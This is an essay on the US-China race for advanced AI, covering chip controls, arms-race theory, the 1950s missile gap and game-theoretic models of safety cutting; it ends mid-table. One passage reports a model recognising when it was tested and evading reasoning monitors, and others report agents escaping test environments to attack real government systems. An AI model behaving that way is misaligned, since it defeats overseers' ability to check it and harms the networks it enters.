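# The race between states for advanced AI and the fear that a system will escape across borders

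## What states compete for and what they fear

States, above all the United States and China, are competing to have the most capable artificial intelligence. Those who favour racing expect the leader to gain economic and military power over everyone else. Those who oppose it fear that hurried rivals will lose control of what they build, or will frighten each other into a war. A more immediate worry is that an AI system that escapes in one country can do damage in another, because countries share the same computer networks. The government of the damaged country may not know at first whether it faces an accident or an attack.

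Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish three dangers: a rival may get ahead, the competition may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. They regard the first two as old concerns in a new form, and the third as new to arms races. A government can have reason both to speed up, because it expects a rival to overtake it, and to slow down, because it doubts that it can control the technology. President Donald Trump expressed both views at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he claimed that the United States led the world and rejected any regulation that might hold the technology back, but he also said that the technology had bad elements and needed watching.

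### Models, weights and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a treaty and look for flaws in a network. The group of models that count as frontier changes every few months.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model's outputs come close to what they want. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's consent, which is why a spy would want to steal them. Most frontier companies keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can refuse a customer or withdraw a model. Other developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall an "open-weight" model once people have downloaded it.

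An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. The difference between an agent and a chatbot matters a good deal for relations between states, because a chatbot's mistake misinforms the person who asked, while an agent may already have logged in to someone else's server when it makes one.

### Superintelligence and the supposed prize

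Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Rendall and colleagues use the term, would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people in almost every field. It remains hypothetical, although American officials now use the word every day. According to VOV's *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, a Vietnamese analysis, Trump told federal agencies in Executive Order 14434 of September 2026 to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in communications without legal force. He used the word in this loose sense in his Shenzhen boast, which was a claim to lead in AI and not an announcement that a superhuman machine exists.

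The strict sense matters because some people expect that a small lead in AI could become decisive. AI systems already help write the software for new AI systems. If better systems speed up that research, and the research produces still better systems, progress could keep accelerating in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. A country that started a few months ahead might then finish far ahead. Some fear that it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival. Rendall and colleagues report worries that such a state could cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrent by finding and destroying their missile submarines or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

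Each step is open to serious doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. They also cite writers who think espionage would soon erase any lead. New ideas also take time to get through procurement and manufacturing. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. He also asks why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh those factors, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it.

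It is also unclear how large a lead anyone has or wants. VOV cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only about 2.7% ahead of its Chinese counterpart in March 2026. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, reads the benchmarks as consistently placing Chinese models months behind. Both can be true, since a small difference in score may take months to close. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, none had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the answer is "the larger, the better". Part of the reasoning comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, who wants democracies to hold as large a lead as possible so that they have room to slow down, but a rival sees only the attempt to widen the gap.

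### Who builds the systems and who governs them

Private companies build the leading systems, most of them in the United States and China. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases between 9 and 18 November, all with closed weights: seven from the American companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and one from Alibaba in China. "One state's system" therefore means a system built under that state's jurisdiction, and seldom one that the government runs. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but companies still built the flagship systems of late 2026.

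American AI companies make decisions that governments would once have made themselves. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of its top model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic mainly restricts this version to organisations that pass the company's own verification. OpenAI likewise decides how much help with hacking the public can get from its models. A foreign ministry that finds an American-built agent in its network cannot conclude from this that Washington sent it, or even knew about it, but it may still hold Washington responsible for what happens within American jurisdiction.

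The US and Chinese governments shape the conditions in which the companies work. The United States limits China's access to advanced chips and opposes global rules on AI. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has spoken for open-source AI and international cooperation. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities push Chinese developers to compete on measures of progress besides the capability of the best model. The two countries may therefore be pursuing different goals.

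### What frontier models could do at the end of 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, which used a small network with weak defences. AISI's post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder test, called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. They spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

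In a cybersecurity simulation, two of OpenAI's models started without any login and recovered the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

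For this test, AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the models' public versions. No security staff were watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a set-up mistake let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could get past a competent team of defenders. It does show that a model can work out a new way into a fairly well-built network with no human help, for less than the price of a plane ticket. AISI also expects that open-weight models may reach comparable ability in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. A company could not then withdraw that ability from anyone.

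OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, on 17 November, the same date as its safety report on the model, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) explains that, on OpenAI's own scale, Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and was the first model the company released to the public at the "High" level for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help improve AI systems. OpenAI thus judges that Astra has a high degree of the ability on which the theory of an intelligence explosion depends, although this is still some way from such an explosion. In tests by the security firm Irregular, no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

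The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the new Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI found the two models similar on most other measures of whether they behave as intended. But if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its developer can vouch for it with less confidence, and a foreign government with less still.

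These abilities help explain why the fear became a concern for governments in 2026. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. What policymakers got was evidence of a more modest threat, agents that can break into computers. By the end of the year, agents had left their test environments and attacked real systems, including those of Australia's health ministry and US government agencies, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. Officials can see that as a problem without having a view on superintelligence. The UN Security Council, which had first discussed AI in 2023, took up loss of control in September 2026.

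### From a race to a war

The fear of war over AI rests on a chain of claims. States that believe they are racing keep secrets. Secrecy leads them to assume the worst about each other, which makes drastic action tempting. Then an AI system escapes and does damage abroad, and the injured state mistakes the damage for an attack. Diplomacy might interrupt this sequence. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

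Leaders are on record as believing in a race, whether or not they are right. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It is harder to tell how much this belief contributes to secrecy. Companies withhold their models' weights, and OpenAI has strengthened its defences against distillation, the training of a rival model on the outputs of its own. But a company with no interest in geopolitics would also protect an expensive product from imitators, so the race between states is only one possible cause.

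Worst-case thinking also appears in how Americans view China. Qian finds that they keep asking whether China has some secret advantage that the benchmarks miss, and she attributes the question more to anxiety than to evidence. The suspicion has persisted despite a good deal of public measurement, which complicates the theory a little and suggests that more openness might calm it less than hoped. Rendall and colleagues add that the question is hard to settle because governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no comparable way to measure AI capability, so two rivals may each conclude that they would win.

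The idea that suspicion could drive a state to drastic action is theoretical, but history supports it. States have gone to war because they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would easily happen again, because superintelligence is still hypothetical, an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war. They think a similar gamble would be most likely if one country could see that an intelligence explosion had begun in the other.

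AI agents have already escaped in the limited sense that they have reached computers they had no permission to enter. The idea that a government would mistake such an event for a rival's attack and retaliate is still a theory. Confusion about causes is easy to imagine. Engadget's report on Zero Energy mentions people who wonder whether AI attacks, or even rogue AI, connect recent hacks and outages. A state could misread an accident even without a race, but long suspicion would make the mistake more likely and slower to correct.

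Diplomacy has begun, but no crisis has tested it yet. Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, their governments discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, and that month they agreed on a channel for doing so. Two days before the meeting, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The US government evidently finds it easier to accept an arrangement for the two rivals to warn each other than common rules on what either may build.

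## Is it an arms race, and does believing so make it one?

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up military power, each largely in response to the other. Britain and Germany had one in battleships before the First World War. Germany began building a large fleet, Britain built more ships to stay ahead, and Germany then enlarged its plans. Two countries that spend heavily on AI because they want faster economic growth are not in an arms race, since they aren't building military power and each would keep spending if the other stopped.

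The AI race fits the definition of an arms race awkwardly. The same model can draft a sales letter and help an air force choose targets, so a government cannot easily tell how much of a rival's AI spending is military. The openly military share is small. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts the US Defense Department's 2024 budget request for AI at $1.8 billion, more than double the 2021 figure. By comparison, Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

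Commercial competition differs from a race between states. A company that falls behind loses customers but can merge with its rival or leave the market, whereas a state cannot leave and may fear for its survival. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks that people confuse the two. The title of one of his articles, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, sums up his view.

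The word "race" also suggests a finishing line. The space race had one, since everybody could see whether people had landed on the Moon. Hyperdimensional's essay *The Bitter Lessons* instead compares the United States and China to ships sailing towards a place that neither can picture. The essayist contributed to the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race", and admits to disliking that title. An article in Lawfare makes the same objection about military AI, where states keep adding dangerous capabilities without reaching an end point.

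If the AI race has a finishing line, so that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the others for good, second place would be worthless and almost any risk might seem justified. In an ordinary arms race, a state can survive coming second. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States and remained a superpower for four decades. Trump talks as if the AI race does have a finishing line. In September 2026 he said that the contest with China would have only a winner and a loser, and he doubted that anyone could come second, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026). He did not explain what winning would mean.

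### Why rivals arm

States can end up in an arms race that none of them wants. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, and both end up worse off. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and the two are hard to tell apart in AI. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a continued American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He may well have meant it defensively, but a model that is good at finding holes in American networks so that engineers can close them is also good at finding holes in Chinese ones, and officials in Beijing have to plan for that.

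The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the two classic accounts of such rivalries in the 1970s. In the spiral model, fear drives both sides. Each knows that its own intentions are peaceful, assumes that the other knows it too, and so reads the other's build-up as a sign of aggression. The usual example is Europe before 1914, and the remedy is for a state to reassure its rival by holding back where it safely can and letting the rival see what it is doing. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is watching for weakness. The usual example is Hitler in the 1930s, and the remedy is to build up strength and make credible threats. Each remedy makes the other problem worse, because firmness further frightens a state that is acting out of fear, while concessions encourage one that is looking for a chance to expand.

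The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had earlier written the spiral as a pair of equations. Let x be one country's armaments and y the other's. Then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two countries arm. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how much the cost of its existing arms holds it back, and g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead it to arm even without a rival. The build-up settles at some level if kl is smaller than ab, but if kl is larger, each round of building tends to provoke a bigger one.

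Real governments do not behave like equations, but the equations help show how a mistaken belief could start a race. A government can react only to its estimate of y. If that estimate is too high, the government will build more than the true value of y justifies. If the rival does not react (l is zero), the mistake does little more than waste money. If the rival does react, y rises towards the false estimate, and after some years the belief may become true. So it is important to know both whether China is racing now and how strongly it responds to US actions.

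Charles Glaser, another political scientist, argues that arming can be the best choice even for a state that wants only to be safe, when attacking is easier than defending or when new technology makes existing weapons obsolete. Those who favour racing for superintelligence tend to believe that both conditions hold for AI. Their conclusion is reasonable if these premises are right, and much of the dispute is about whether they are.

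### What the United States is doing

The clearest American call for a race is still the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The original Manhattan Project was a secret government project to build the atomic bomb before Germany could, so the comparison implies that AGI would be a decisive weapon. But the Commission only advises Congress and cannot start such a programme itself.

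Politicians in both US parties talk about beating China at AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Trump told CBS in November 2026 that he did not mind guardrails but opposed any regulation that would leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to the Financial Express article *'China has no guardrails'*.

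This is evidence of what politicians believe or find useful to say. Race talk also helps companies lobby for public money and favourable rules. Transformer reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave the rivalry as a reason for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. A company that wants these things may still be right about China, but its claims are weak evidence.

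Chip controls are better evidence because they cost American companies sales. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. According to Transformer, some of its officials came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

The Trump administration extended the controls on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies had been using data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train models on chips they could not import. Suppliers now need an American licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access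 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is far fewer than companies use to train a frontier model. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them to Chinese customers.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes such measures just before a meeting with Beijing, which suggests that the rule was partly a bargaining move. Domestic politics also played a part, because the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips.

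Other decisions have loosened controls. China can still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, under licence. Rendall and colleagues regard such loosening as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. The November rule also abolished a Biden-era regulation that included controls on the export of model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), although the government had never enforced that regulation.

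This is partly because American officials mean different things by winning. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said that victory would mean a world running on American technology, and argued that Chinese AI on American chips was better than giving China a reason to make its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Both treat the race largely as a contest for market share. It is hard to see why anyone would risk war over that, or why a government would sell chips to its rival if it expected the race to be decided within a few years.

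### What China is doing

There is evidence that China wants to lead in AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In March 2025 the government announced a state-backed fund of 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) for technology start-ups, with AI among the main fields, according to Today Headline's *The ‘competition going on for supremacy’ between China and the U.S*. The e-commerce company Alibaba pledged $53 billion over three years for cloud computing and AI. John Denton, head of the International Chamber of Commerce, said China was making "huge, highly risky macroeconomic bets" to lead a technological revolution.

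Some of this competition is military. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act faster than an enemy. Beijing also appears to regard its AI researchers as a strategic asset. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its leading AI specialists to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons.

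The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. According to Transformer, China's newest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, includes a promise to explore ways to develop it. Trump has also claimed that Xi told him in May 2026 that the two countries were "fighting for it" (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi*). That is only Trump's account of a private conversation, and he had an interest in telling it that way.

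Critics of the race story think that China's government is not racing for superintelligence and has other priorities. Transformer notes that the government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through existing industries, strengthen the economy and ease the problems of an ageing population. The agency that leads China's economic planning has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that a country can benefit from even if another had them first. Beijing has also not tried to centralize the country's computing power, which a serious state project on the American model would require. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, which they expect to need a body and experience of the physical world.

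Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They find less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already doubted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race to AGI was under way, though they acknowledged that some people seemed to believe one had begun. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in "The most dangerous fiction", a book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote. He argues that people linked to the United States constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race for superintelligence.

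Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh repeatedly, and the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with him, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. A secret programme would also not appear in a Five-Year Plan, and the absence of central control over computing may reflect a shortage of chips as much as a lack of interest. Still, anyone who asserts that China is racing for superintelligence should be able to point to something it does that a country without such a programme would not. State funds, a self-sufficient chip industry and faster military decisions are not evidence of this kind, because China would want all of them anyway.

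The evidence fits a serious technological rivalry that includes an arms race in military AI. It does not yet show two states racing for superintelligence. That assessment could change quickly, because China's Five-Year Plan leaves open the option of pursuing superintelligence and some people at Chinese companies would like to build it.

### The missile gap

The United States has acted on a mistaken belief in a race before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, able to carry a nuclear warhead to America, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype missiles by mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought it could have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. These larger figures were estimates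 of what Soviet factories could produce if the leadership chose to, but in public debate they easily became forecasts of what it would do.

Several parties had reasons to keep estimates of the Soviet missile force high. The US Air Force, which wanted missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the charge that the Eisenhower administration had let a "missile gap" open. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped to gain the benefits of military strength without paying for it, but his boasts helped persuade the Americans to build more missiles.

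U-2 spy planes had found few signs of deployed missiles, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the missiles might have been elsewhere. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights together. The missile gap was in fact in America's favour. By September 1961, after further satellite missions, the estimate of Soviet launchers was down to between 10 and 25, and even that was probably too high.

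The correction came too late to prevent the build-up. After Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration sped up its missile programmes. Kennedy accelerated them again in early 1961, even though his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that he saw no missile gap. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and hundreds more missiles in submarines. Many historians think that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet weakness. The Soviet Union then built intercontinental missiles in large numbers, and by about 1970 it had more than the United States, as Americans had wrongly believed in 1960.

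The two countries were enemies with nuclear weapons, and both would have built missiles in any case. But the false belief seems to have made the American build-up larger and faster, which gave the Soviet leadership a stronger reason to respond. In Richardson's terms, k and l were both well above zero.

The comparison with AI holds politically. Rendall and colleagues point out that groups with privileged information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before, and they see a resemblance in the AI industry's lobbying. But a rival's AI capabilities are harder to measure than its missiles were. Missiles of that period stood on large launch sites near railways, so one good set of photographs could settle the argument. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it cannot show which model runs inside or what that model can do. Outsiders can test only the models that a rival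 has released. A false belief about AI could therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

AI also spreads in a way that missiles do not, because rivals rapidly copy knowledge about it, as the Lawfare article notes. This makes a permanent lead harder to keep, which weakens the case for racing. But missiles earn nothing, and their cost eventually restrains the government that buys them, whereas an AI company can sell its models and spend the income on better ones. The restraining effect of cost, which Richardson called *a*, is therefore weaker for AI, so the race might last longer.

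### Could the belief come true again?

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" already under way, in which American controls push China to seek leverage of its own, possibly over Taiwan, and China's response leads to tougher controls. The chip market offers some support for this. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. The low orders are consistent with the spiral model's explanation, that the controls taught China not to depend on American suppliers, but also with the deterrence model's, that China always meant to become independent and selling it chips only buys it time.

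Talk of a race can also weaken people in China who want to slow down. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for those in China who argued for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it shows how one country's rhetoric might feed the spiral by strengthening officials in the other who want to race.

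The timing of events limits how much the theory can explain. China adopted its AI plan in 2017, five years before the main chip controls, so the controls cannot have created its ambition. After four years of controls, Beijing still has no visible crash programme for superintelligence. It has so far responded mainly by pursuing chips and other sources of leverage. That may change if American leaders keep announcing that the loser gets nothing. Rendall and colleagues fear that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story takes hold.

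They think such a race would be a bad bet for the United States even on its own terms. The country that started it might not win. War would become more likely because each side would be unsure of the balance of power and afraid it was about to shift, and automated weapons would leave less time to decide in a crisis. The risk of losing control of AI would also grow. Developers do not yet know how to make sure that an AI system pursues the goals they intend (the alignment problem), and racing would leave them less time to work it out. Planners in the 1950s did not face this danger, because missiles had no goals of their own.

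Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. Like Amodei, he wanted a lead large enough to leave time for safety, and he thought it would also let the United States negotiate international rules from strength. His advice matches the deterrence model's, with a safety argument added. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes China would not go to war while the lead grew, and that Washington would actually use its lead for safety. They see little sign under Trump that Washington would do so. The plan seems weakest where it depends on a government choosing to slow down in the middle of a race.

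Some steps make sense under either model. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share what they learn about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use nuclear weapons without authorisation. This made Soviet weapons slightly less likely to go off by accident without making them more threatening.

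## Why competitors might cut safety

Working safely slows an AI developer down because the developer has to test each model, look for ways it might do harm, and hold it back if the tests go badly. *Against racing to AGI* points out that tests are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping, since it will continue whatever the results. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

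Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced a similar choice. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the US government to wait for more calculations. The calculations made this look very unlikely, but Teller and his colleagues still worried about it until after the first test, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). They went ahead partly because the government did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

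Opponents of regulation now use the same reasoning. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual US states, and the ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The ban never became law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* attributes such arguments to the belief that moving a month faster does more for national security than any oversight could.

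### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure, which later researchers have built on. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

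A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. Enmity, e, is how much the team minds a rival winning safely. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − d. It would then win, with a probability of about s − d that its AI is safe. If the follower accepts defeat instead, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the follower values that at 1 − e. So it overtakes only if

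s − d > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting the follower, so it chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of d = 0.1, the leader chooses s = 0.1 if e = 1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. It chooses 0.2 if e = 0.5, and 0.5 if e = 0.2. A more hostile follower will accept more danger to win, so the leader must choose a lower s to stay ahead. If e = 0.5 and the leader chose s = 0.3, the follower would overtake it with a safety level of about 0.2, because the follower prefers a 20% chance of its own success to a 30% chance of the leader's, which it values half as much.

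The leader in this model fully understands the danger and would rather be careful, but it cuts safety because it expects its rival to do so if it doesn't. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest reducing enmity, for example by sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also find that extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. They recommend steering research towards methods where neglecting safety gains a team little speed, although they admit that this depends largely on the technology itself.

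In the model, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, which may be too pessimistic. Supporters of racing argue that safety researchers need advanced AI systems to study, so safety and capability partly advance together. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that some companies found that well-designed rules made their development smoother. If precautions reduce capability less than in the model, the leader has less reason to skip them. But some precautions, such as delaying a release, do take time.

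### Why knowing more can be worse

One might expect better information about rivals to calm a race. Armstrong and colleagues found that it often does the opposite. They compared races in which no team knows anybody's capability, even its own, with races in which each team knows its own capability and races in which everyone knows everyone's. Capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

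| Enmity and range of capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's is relatively careful, because it cannot tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but it then wins only if its rival is weak too, which is uncommon when capabilities vary widely. If both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut safety when they find that they are almost level, which happens more often than both being weak. The exception is the last row of the table, where enmity is low and skill counts for little. There, making both capabilities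 public is safer than each team knowing only its own.

A team may not know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That is less true now that companies publish test results for every new model.

The model also rules out the mistake Americans made about Soviet missiles. A team may not know exactly how strong its rival is, but it knows the true odds of each possible strength, so it doesn't systematically overestimate the threat. The model therefore leaves out one of the main benefits of openness, which is correcting false beliefs. Its result supports caution about revealing that a race is close, but not secrecy in general.

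### Adding luck

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed this, since research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the first of two states wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. An advantage of 0.1 gives the stronger state about a 52% chance of winning if m = 1, 65% if m = 6 and more than 99% if m = 50. As m rises without limit, luck disappears and the leader's choice becomes s = d/e again.

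They found that races are usually more dangerous when m is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. When luck largely decides the outcome, a state gains little by cutting safety. Public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In the example they plot, where enmity is 0.9, it becomes riskier at m = 6. Below that, public information is safer because states that are far apart in capability compete less, and states that are close have less to gain from skipping one more precaution.

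This considerably limits the earlier warning about information, but it is hard to say whether m is high or low for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as frontier models are. But the first state to build a slightly better model may win very little, for the reasons Bauschard gives. The value of m depends on what counts as winning, which the governments involved have not specified.

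Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an illustration. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the American and British governments believed that a bomb was feasible, and safety got a smaller share of the effort. A rise in decisiveness could explain the change, but a rise in enmity would explain it about as well, since the United States had also entered the war by then.

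They also considered a race in which the loser can cause a disaster too. This seems closer to AI, where the second-best model may also be dangerous. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because it bears the burden of its own caution while its rival shares the benefit. In the version where neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, safety can fall by half if enmity is at its maximum and both states affect safety equally.

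### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither acted selfishly. If the AI race is like this, each state should race whether or not its rival does. A promise of mutual restraint would then be worthless unless somebody could enforce it.

In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A hunter who leaves to chase a hare gets a small meal for certain but ruins the hunt for the rest. Leaving makes sense only for a hunter who expects the others to leave. If the AI race is like this, two states may race only because neither trusts the other to hold back.

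*Against racing to AGI* starts with a prisoner's dilemma and argues that the true situation is a stag hunt. These are the values that each outcome has for a state at the beginning and end of the argument:

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
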